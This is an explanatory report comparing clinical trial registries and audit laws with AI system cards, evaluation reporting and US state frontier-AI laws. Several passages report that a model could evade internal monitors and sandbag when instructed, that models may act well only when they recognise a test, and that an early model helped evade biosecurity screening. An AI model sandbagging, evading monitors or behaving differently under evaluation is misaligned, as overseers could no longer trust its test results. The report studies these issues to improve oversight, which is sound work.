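The list of trials suggests two more objections. First, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, so the registry can't have fixed their plans at the start, though it could still have limited what researchers reported at the end. Second, ten of the 17 early successes measured intermediate signs such as weight, blood pressure or the narrowing of arteries, while the later trials mostly counted events such as deaths and heart attacks, which are harder to affect. This difference can't fully explain the drop in successes, because about half of the early trials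 that counted such events also succeeded, against one of 21 later ones.

Low success rates are also fairly normal for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covered 120 of them across medicine, and only 33 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Registration probably explains some of the fall that Kaplan and Irvin found, but their 55 trials can't show how much.

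### Switched outcomes

A dated plan is only useful if somebody compares it with the article. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Only 29 of them had a public protocol (a full trial plan) dated before the trial began. For the rest, *COMPare* used the registry entry and, where the sponsor had edited it, its older versions.

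They did not object to changed outcomes as such, since researchers often have good reasons. They objected when the article didn't mention the change. By that standard 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had something wrong:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned primary outcomes that the article correctly reported as primary | 76% |
| Planned secondary outcomes that it correctly reported | 55% |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 5.4 per trial |
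| Trials with at least one primary outcome missing altogether | 19% |

The 87% sounds worse than it is, because a trial counted even if it was missing only one secondary outcome. The last row is more worrying, because those trials appeared in the most prestigious journals, all publicly listed as endorsing the rule against undeclared changes.

The team then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA published none, and The Lancet took an average of 150 days to publish the letters it accepted.

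Editors at Annals of Internal Medicine raised an objection relevant to any registry. They argued that entries are often vague, out of date or wrong, and that they therefore relied mainly on the protocol. They have a point about quality, since for one trial the team found three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period. But most of the 67 trials had no public protocol from before the trial began, so readers could not check the reported outcomes against one.

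The New England Journal of Medicine replied that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves. This comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial, and few doctors will do it. The journals' own reviewers had access to the archive all along. The evidence is fairly discouraging for the idea that publishing a plan makes people follow it.

### Results on time

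Missing results are much easier to find than switched ones because a computer can find them. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded all 316,342 trials in the registry in September 2019. They wrote a program that applied the regulation's criteria to each entry, and excluded any trial whose status was unclear. This left 4,209 trials that the law covered and whose results were due.

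Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of these trials (40.9%) and late for another 964. They had submitted none for the remaining 1,523. The share submitted on time had not improved since July 2018.

Companies met the deadline in 50% of cases, compared with 34% for universities and other sponsors outside industry, and 31% for the US government (Fierce Biotech's *More than half clinical trials still hidden from public view*). More experienced sponsors also did better. After adjusting for other differences, those with the most registered trials had about 17 times the odds of reporting results as those with the fewest.

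These figures cover only the registry, and some of the missing results had probably appeared in journals. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in the registry, but 81% had reported results somewhere within five years. Researchers had registered just 64% of the trials in advance, about a decade after the journals' rule. DeVito and colleagues point out that the registry is often the only place where a trial's results appear, and that its results are in many respects more complete than those in the journal article.

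The latest official figure is a little better. The Food and Drug Administration, which enforces the law, found that 29.6% of trials "highly likely" to be covered had no results (FDA, 2026), compared with 36% in the 2019 study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency did not say which years it had examined.

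There is better evidence that the 2007 duty increased reporting. *Design, reporting, and research focus of neurology and psychiatry drug trials (2020–2023)* (2026) found that about 20% of trials in those fields completed before the duty have results in the registry, compared with roughly 60% of those completed since. Other things changed over those years, but a threefold rise is hard to explain without the law. The duty seems to have worked on most sponsors but not on a large minority.

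People disagree about why that minority doesn't report. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time of the 2026 announcement, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in the FDA law blog post *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, mostly blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. The pattern across sponsors mostly supports their explanation, since universities and the government report worse than companies do, even though they have less to gain from hiding a failed drug. A 2018 survey, cited in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, also found that only 35% of academic organizations had a policy on reporting results.

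However, a company's overdue trial is more likely than anyone else's to stay unreported. Some of those companies may have closed and others may be hiding something, but the registry alone doesn't show which.

### Fines that the FDA has not imposed

The penalties are severe on paper. The maximum fine is now $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, so a trial one year overdue could cost its sponsor $5.5 million. The government can also withhold research grants.

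The FDA enforces the rules in stages, starting with a warning called a pre-notice. If the sponsor does nothing, the agency reviews the case and can issue a Notice of Noncompliance. The sponsor then has 30 days to correct the problem before it risks a fine.

The FDA sent 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026, about 18 a year, but only eight formal notices. It issued the first formal notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. As of July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, a public table of these notices, listed no fines against the eight sponsors. The agency sent two more notices in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

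In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily.

Sponsors in Europe can also be fined for not reporting results but rarely are, and in France only 21% of public-sector trials that finished in 2021 had results in a registry within three years, compared with 69% of private ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026).

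Outsiders have pushed the FDA with some success. In February 2020 a federal court extended the duty to report results to trials from 2007 to 2017 that the government had treated as exempt. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, later petitioned the agency to publish its pre-notices and start issuing fines. The FDA agreed to publish the notices but refused the request on fines, citing its discretion (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

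### Outsiders who keep count

DeVito and colleagues' program became a public website, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which the University of Oxford still maintains. It lists overdue trials by name, ranks sponsors and estimates the fines that the US government could have collected. Its makers say they do this because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance.

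The tracker depends on three ordinary features of the registry. Completion dates are in a fixed field, anyone can download the whole database, and each sponsor is legally responsible for the accuracy of its own entries, so a sponsor that enters a wrong date has no grounds to object when the tracker lists its trial as late.

It is harder to show that being listed changes anyone's behaviour. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a campaign that used the tracker to press 39 sponsors that had poor records. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, though some got worse. The campaign had no comparison group, and such a small rise could easily be due to chance. Reporting improved more in Europe, but a legal duty, a public tracker and press attention all arrived there together, according to *Institutional dashboards on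 clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* (2023).

Trackers seem to be good at finding non-compliance but weak at ending it. They save the regulator most of the work of detecting it, so a lack of evidence can't explain why the FDA has issued so few notices.

### What AI evaluations could borrow

The most useful feature to copy is the advance list of tests. Before its final round of testing, an AI developer would file the name of each evaluation, the model version, the result that would count as a warning and the planned release date. When the system card came out, anyone could check it against the list and see which tests had no reported result. California's SB 53 requires a developer to disclose its tests only at release, when it already knows the results.

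Safety frameworks already commit developers to some tests in advance. They are a poor substitute for a dated list, since companies can rewrite them.

The list would have to allow for changes, because testers may discover a new danger halfway through and shouldn't ignore it just because it wasn't on the form. The rule that Goldacre and colleagues applied would work here too, so developers could change the plan as long as they declared the change.

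The timing of registration is much harder to copy for AI evaluations. A clinical trial is slow and difficult to hide. It has a written protocol, an ethics board has to approve it before the first patient joins, and hospitals and volunteers know it is happening. An AI developer can run an evaluation thousands of times a day on its own computers. It could run the test privately, see how the model scored and only then register it, and the entry would still predate the official result.

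Repetition makes this worse. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of looking safe on a particular test. If the developer runs the test 20 times and the runs are independent, the chance that the model looks safe at least once is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

A developer could register a test plan, run the test many times and report only one good result, and the registry entry would show nothing wrong. To prevent this, the entry would need to state how many runs the developer will make and which of them will count, and an outsider would need to check the logs. Alternatively, an outside group could keep the test questions secret and run the final evaluation once. Either way, the registry would depend on an auditor or tester with access to the company, which ClinicalTrials.gov has largely operated without.

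A drug stays the same after its trial, but a developer can change a model without changing its name, so a large enough update should require a new registry entry. Even then, different developers' results wouldn't be comparable.

Early on, researchers registered trials in large part because medical journals required it for publication. AI developers don't need a journal's permission to release a model, so an AI registry would have to rely more on law. That law should probably cover government testers too, because US agencies have followed their own rule on trials poorly.

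The regulator should also publish the facts that determine whether the law applies. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps some of these confidential for commercial reasons, and DeVito and colleagues had to leave out every trial whose status depended on them. For AI, the equivalent facts are the computing power used in training and the company's revenue. If a registry kept those secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether a missing entry was legally required.

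## System cards and evaluation results on developers' own sites

System cards have no equivalent of the government library where drug companies must file their trial results. Apart from a few legal minimums, each AI developer decides what its cards contain, where to publish them and when to rewrite them.

### A card from November 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, the same day as the two models it describes, GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. It is available as web pages and as a PDF. It has a change log, a safety overview, and short sections on the training data and on how OpenAI uses the models internally.

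In the core of the card, OpenAI applies its safety framework to three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each one, it separates the tests that help determine the official risk level from those it ran only for information. The card then covers the safeguards and the ways someone might use the models to cause harm.

A few ratings summarize much of this. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both models are rated "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, and only Astra is rated "High" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) explains that a Critical cybersecurity rating means the model, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each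 step.

Cards also contain results that a company might prefer to leave out. According to the September card, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

Outside groups do some of the testing. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its final report four days before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with some safeguards switched off, that rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every time. SecureBio published its account in its own newsletter on December 2, fifteen days after the system card, so the full evidence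 on this release is in at least two places.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card section by section within four days, mostly skipping anything that looked as expected. Such reviews do for system cards some of what analysts' reports do for company accounts, but there are far fewer of them.

### From short cards to 319 pages

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents that would state a model's intended uses and report how well it worked for different groups of people. The format became popular on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and researchers have since analyzed 32,000 of the cards there. Developers of frontier models later began publishing much longer documents about the whole product, such as the 319-page card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026.

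Publishing a model's card on the day of release was at first only a custom, and companies sometimes did not follow it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before its model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August.

In each case, people were already using the model while outsiders had no card to check. A company's own website doesn't show that a card is overdue, whereas a missing result is easy to spot on ClinicalTrials.gov.

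### Measuring what companies leave out

Two recent projects have tried to score how complete the documentation is, and they disagree sharply about some companies.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored 50 models automatically, using only public material:

1. They drew up a list of things that developers ought to disclose, such as training data or tests for deception, and gave each a weight. Critical risks and safety tests together make up 45% of the score.
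2. For each model and each item, a program searched the web for relevant documents.
3. Three language models separately judged whether the information was detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority decided.

The exercise cost less than $3 in total. Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI scored about 80%, and most companies scored below 60%. Deception, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety are each worth four points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models. The models lost 148 points for missing information on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety.

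The exact scores may be unreliable because the paper doesn't compare the language models' judgements with those of human readers, and it puts the number of items at 23 although its own table lists 36. Its simpler findings are more reliable. Mamirov and colleagues looked at five frontier models' documents and 100 Hugging Face cards and found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, but only about 65% mentioned safety evaluations, often superficially.

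*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to a model's effects after release. Companies can submit a report on their own practices, and if they don't, the researchers collect the information themselves.

| Edition | Average score out of 100 | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|
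| 2023 | 37 | Public documents only |
| 2024 | 58 | Companies' own reports, which could include new disclosures |
| 2025 | 41 | Companies' reports for seven, the researchers' own search for six; new and stricter indicators |

The index's scores rose and then fell, but its method changed each time, so they aren't directly comparable. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from companies disclosing new facts in reports requested for the index. Some of the fall in 2025 must come from the stricter indicators, but the index doesn't show how much.

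The details provide better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. New criteria probably don't fully explain that drop, since IBM rose to 95 under the same ones. Companies also became less willing to take part. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024 and 30% in 2025.

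xAI is near the top of Mamirov and colleagues' ranking and shares last place in the index, with 14 points. The two projects ask different questions. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses, which carry a lot of weight in the first scheme. The index gives about a third of its points for the data, labour and computing power that went into the model. A registry would have to settle the same question before it could call a filing complete, and a single score would probably hide more than a list of missing items.

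### Edits, withdrawals and copies

OpenAI edited the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates within four weeks of publishing it. It added limitations to the section on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It deleted a chart it thought was confusing and added appendices on products the original card had not covered. It also corrected the results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the test incorrectly.

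The change log dates and explains each edit, which is more than Zhu usually found for safety frameworks. But it doesn't give the old HealthBench figures or show the deleted chart. For its first 19 days, the card contained figures that OpenAI later corrected, so an article that quoted them accurately would now look wrong to anyone who checked the card.

Anthropic revised its card for Claude Fable 5 two days after release. Most of the changes logged in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) are small, such as corrections to figures labelled with the wrong model's name. One larger change was made because Anthropic had altered how the released model responds when someone tries to use it to develop frontier AI. Outside the section on the model's welfare, the card now describes only the new behaviour, so someone studying what the model did in its first two days would need the old card.

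Anthropic suspended the model the next day, June 12, after the US government issued an export-control directive, but left the card online. The software company Bike4Mind kept its own copy of the card, according to its *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The 26-megabyte PDF was too big to store with the company's code, so Bike4Mind put it in a separate local archive that outsiders can't consult.

Some formats make documents harder to copy. Anthropic published the compliance framework that California law requires in a web viewer with no obvious way to download the file or copy the text. One reader got Claude, Anthropic's own model, to retrieve the PDF by intercepting the traffic between the page and the server. Automatic archives that rely on ordinary links may well miss documents published this way.

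A few outsiders track changes. ConductAtlas (2026) logs edits to the page of OpenAI's GPT-5 card, which came out in August 2025. Its first logged change dates from August 2026, and the changes it describes that month only swap links to other OpenAI articles. A tracker can't recover versions from before it started, and it needs a way to distinguish new links from new safety claims. Zhu's archive makes that distinction, but it covers safety frameworks, not system cards.

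None of the edits above looks like an attempt to hide something, and most made the card more accurate. Companies would presumably make fewer corrections if they could never change a filing, so a public archive should accept new versions freely.

### Why two scores on one test may not match

Keeping every card would not make the cards' results comparable, because a score also depends on the "harness", the software that gives the model the test, stores what the model has done so far and sends back its answers.

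GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are an extreme example. In this test a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score compares how efficiently it plays with how efficiently people do. ARC Prize, which runs the test, used two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarize long games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, among others:

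| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model's scores on the same games ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. It scored far higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard harness.

Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, while the 99.9% did not, and that TNW had made the same mistake. The fair comparison is under the standard harness, where the newer model scored 62.7%, a large improvement on 7.8% but well short of a perfect score.

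OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticizes the standard harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest moves once a game got long. With both settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is reasonable. Its products use those settings, so the higher score is closer to what customers get. ARC Prize prefers a generic harness because it treats every company's model alike. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with labels, which seems right for a registry too.

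The number of attempts matters as well. The GPT-6 Astra card reports that the model withstood 99.79% of one kind of attack, hidden malicious instructions in material it reads, up from 96.23%. An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt were independent,

chance of withstanding n attempts = (chance of withstanding one)^n

If attempts were independent, the chance of success on all 100 would be 0.9979^100 ≈ 81% with the newer figure and 0.9623^100 ≈ 2% with the older one. Real attempts are not independent, so these are only illustrations. But two companies whose models behave identically could publish 99.8% and 81% if one reports success per attempt and the other reports success over 100 attempts.

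Anyone testing a model for dangerous abilities also has to decide how hard to push it and which safeguards to switch off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra filters that pass risky requests to an older model. On cybersecurity tests, Anthropic (2026) found Mythos far ahead of that older model and Fable roughly level with it. The Mythos result shows what a thief could do with the stolen model, and the Fable result shows what an ordinary customer can do. Anthropic states which version it tested in each case, and a registry entry without that information would be close to useless.

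Results are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that scores from its older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because the test questions, the grading and the company's policies change. Even the figures for older models in a new card may come from later versions of those models. OpenAI also drops tests once its models do nearly perfectly on them, as it did with two tests of hidden instructions in the GPT-6 Astra card. Dropping them is sensible, but readers can then no longer track those results from one model to the next.

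When companies don't publish their test settings, readers have to guess how the tests were run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results and reports that 96.5% of the combinations of model and benchmark (a standard test) lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun them. Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing for 93.9%. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, every result lacked the plan and the limits that the tester had set.

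In 180 cases where a developer and an independent group had both reported a model's result on the same benchmark, the independent groups filled in 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers filled in none. Some developers may have given their settings in PDFs that were not added to the shared data, so the true gap could be smaller. Wan and colleagues, who read the companies' documents directly, also found too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the evaluations.

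Independent checks are rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where different organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold does not account for random variation, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

### When a model recognizes a test

The text of a test often contains clues that it is a test, and an AI model can respond differently because of them. On a test of behaviour, a model may act well only because the situation looks like a test. On a test of dangerous abilities, it may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, so that its developer judges it safer than it is.

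Developers look for this mainly by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. OpenAI counts how often a model's reasoning mentions how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. In fewer cases, the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI revised this section of the GPT-6 Astra card after publication to stress that it measures only what the model writes down.

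That limitation is serious. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's awareness of evaluations is significant and "not always verbalized", so a count of written remarks can miss cases. GPT-6 Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning contains, and it could sandbag without detection when OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. The findings show that the model can hide such behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would do so unprompted.

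More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks contain fewer clues than artificial tests, but outsiders can't rerun them because they come from a company's private work. Publishing the questions could let later models train on them. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

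For a registry, a reported failure is more informative than a reported pass. A failure shows that the model can misbehave, but a model might pass either because it generally behaves well or because it guessed it was being tested. An entry should at least state how often the model appeared to recognize the test and how the developer measured that.

### Shared stores of cards and results

The figures on missing settings come from two linked projects that aim to build a common record of evaluation results. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation, runs both. Every Eval Ever is a data format and a public collection of results, with fixed fields for the settings and for who ran the test. Evaluation Cards combines those results with information about the benchmarks and models, and displays them on a website for researchers and policymakers.

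The site's most useful idea is to record the exact test version, source and measure behind every score. "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is ambiguous because MATH is a family of mathematics tests. The site traces the number to a version called MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with accuracy as the measure. It keeps scores separate when these details differ, even if both are labeled "MATH". Because companies choose names freely, the software also treats "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as possible names for the same model.

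The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* describes a site that never estimates a missing score, shows developers' and outsiders' results side by side without merging them, and displays empty fields as prominently as full ones. By June 2026 the site covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. One encouraging result is that independent reporting is more common for safety benchmarks than for tests of general ability.

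The project depends on volunteers and on what companies choose to publish. The typical benchmark has about three of the 28 fields filled in. The field for a link to a plan registered before the test, the safeguard that clinical trials rely on, is empty for every benchmark. English-language tests and the largest models are over-represented. The site records scores, but much of what matters in a system card is argument, such as why a company thinks its safeguards are good enough. Each score links to the document it came from, so if a company edits the document, the link may lead to a different number.

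Reporting standards tell developers what to write. STREAM, from 2025, lists what a company should report about tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Vague wording in a card does the most harm in this area, because readers have to take the company's word for the result. But a standard like this doesn't come with a collection of reports. In Reuel and colleagues' comparison of such schemes, STREAM only partly covers what to report, and it has no data format for results and no way to track whether anyone follows it.

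Health care has something closer to a registry. The Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose supporters include large American hospital systems, designed a standard model card for medical AI and announced a free central store for completed cards. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards*, vendors would submit cards, and a mostly automated system would check that each one was complete and followed the instructions. The system would accept the card or return it for more detail, and a person would review some of the decisions.

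Acceptance into the store is a "stamp of approval" for filling in the card correctly. The store doesn't check whether the card's claims are true, so hospitals still have to find out for themselves whether the product works on their patients. Vendors can tick a box on the card if an independent party has validated the model. The coalition had planned to certify laboratories to do this validation and to have two running by the end of 2024, but when it announced the store, it had given no public update on them for months.

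Even so, the coalition's members buy the products, which gives it an advantage over the other schemes. Vendors who want to sell to those hospitals have a commercial reason to submit a card, much as researchers registered trials because journals required it. Frontier developers sell to millions of customers, few of whom could demand a card in a standard format. Governments and the largest companies probably could, by making it a condition of their contracts.

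## Laws that require publication on a company's own site

The simplest kind of documentation law requires each company to post a document on its own website, and the government keeps no copy. New York City did this in 2023 for software that screens job applicants. California, New York State and Illinois have since taken the same approach to frontier AI developers. The city's law has been in force the longest, so researchers have had time to check what employers posted.

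### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 after two postponements, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to employers in the city that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote. Every year an independent auditor must test the software for bias by race and sex. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software.

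The core of each audit is one calculation for each group of applicants:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination (the "four-fifths rule"). Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it would risk a lawsuit under other laws.

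For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). These numbers are surprisingly low, given that surveys suggest hiring software is common.

The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives that score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human decisions. Two employers could buy identical software and only one would have to publish an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to explain the decision to anyone.

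An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply. It might also have an audit and have chosen not to post it, or have posted it where nobody would look. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

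Employers also have a reason not to publish. An employer that posts a bad ratio gives future plaintiffs evidence, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish. A discrimination suit can cost far more than the maximum fine, which is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

### Searching for the audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and found 44 reports from 31 organizations, covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

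The city keeps no central collection of the audit reports, so some disappeared while researchers were studying them. Employers and auditors often overwrote the old audit by posting the new year's at the same web address. One report vanished before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they dropped it from their data. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and they could not tell whether the other employers had skipped the audit, stopped using the software or moved the page.

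The reports were also hard to compare. They came as PDFs, slides and web pages, and 86% of the audits left out the legally required date when the employer began using the software. Without version numbers, readers couldn't tell whether a better ratio meant the software had changed.

Collecting the audits revealed problems that no single report would have shown. Several employers had posted results that seemed to come from the same analysis. This may have been legitimate, because the law lets auditors pool data across employers, but a reader of one company's page could not tell how much of the data came from that company. A few auditors used invented data, and some had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function.

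Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above didn't state their sex, and all of them were women. If none advanced, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 150 and the impact ratio would be 0.53. If all advanced, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for every audit that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that one group is unlikely to account for all the missing applicants. When they assumed that those applicants resembled the rest, the share fell to 28%, which still makes a posted "pass" doubtful.

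### The city's own checks

The law relies on complaints, but applicants seldom know that software rejected them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the city when they published.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in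 the same audits.

The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software.

A central archive would have made the audits easier to find and preserved the old ones. It wouldn't have shown the city which employers were missing, because the law requires employers to tell applicants, but not the city, that they use the software. It also wouldn't have improved the department's 32 reviews, because the department already had those documents and needed someone competent to read them.

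### Three states, one template

The three state laws avoid the vaguest part of the city's law because they define a frontier developer by computing power and a large one by revenue. All three use the same figures, 10^26 operations and $500 million a year. The texts share whole paragraphs, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a single regulatory template that California wrote and the other two states adapted.

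The California, Illinois and New York laws all require frontier developers to post a transparency report with each new model, and require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's wording is slightly stricter because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk (New York State Senate, 2026), while California and Illinois require only a description of how the company "approaches" it.

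The redaction rules are also the same. A company may remove material to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted information for five years. No official has to approve a redaction in advance, though the state can challenge one later. Outsiders can see only the company's description of what it removed.

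| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with two duties a year later |
| Documents on the company's site | Framework, transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports, audit summary and redacted audit report |
| What the company must keep | Redacted information, 5 years | Redacted information, 5 years | Redacted information, 5 years; full audit report, as long as a frontier model is in use plus 5 years |
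| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| State's yearly summary of incidents | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |
| State's public list of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

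Only large developers face the penalties. A smaller frontier developer must also post transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clauses don't mention it.

Second, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes the framework close to a binding rule, although the company can rewrite it. As with misleading statements, a court would need the version that applied at the time, and none of the three laws requires the company to keep old versions online.

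### When the Illinois duties start

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* both say that the Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text from the Illinois General Assembly delays two of the duties:

- **From January 1, 2027:** transparency reports with new models, incident reports, confidential summaries of risks from internal use, the ban on misleading statements, and a disclosure statement that large developers must file with the state.
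- **From January 1, 2028:** the published safety framework and the yearly independent audit. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

The act attaches the 2027 date only to the disclosure statement. The other duties in the first group have no dates of their own, so they start when the act takes effect. As a result, in 2027 a large developer must summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, a year before Illinois requires it to have a framework. This hardly matters in practice, because California already requires the same kind of company to publish one.

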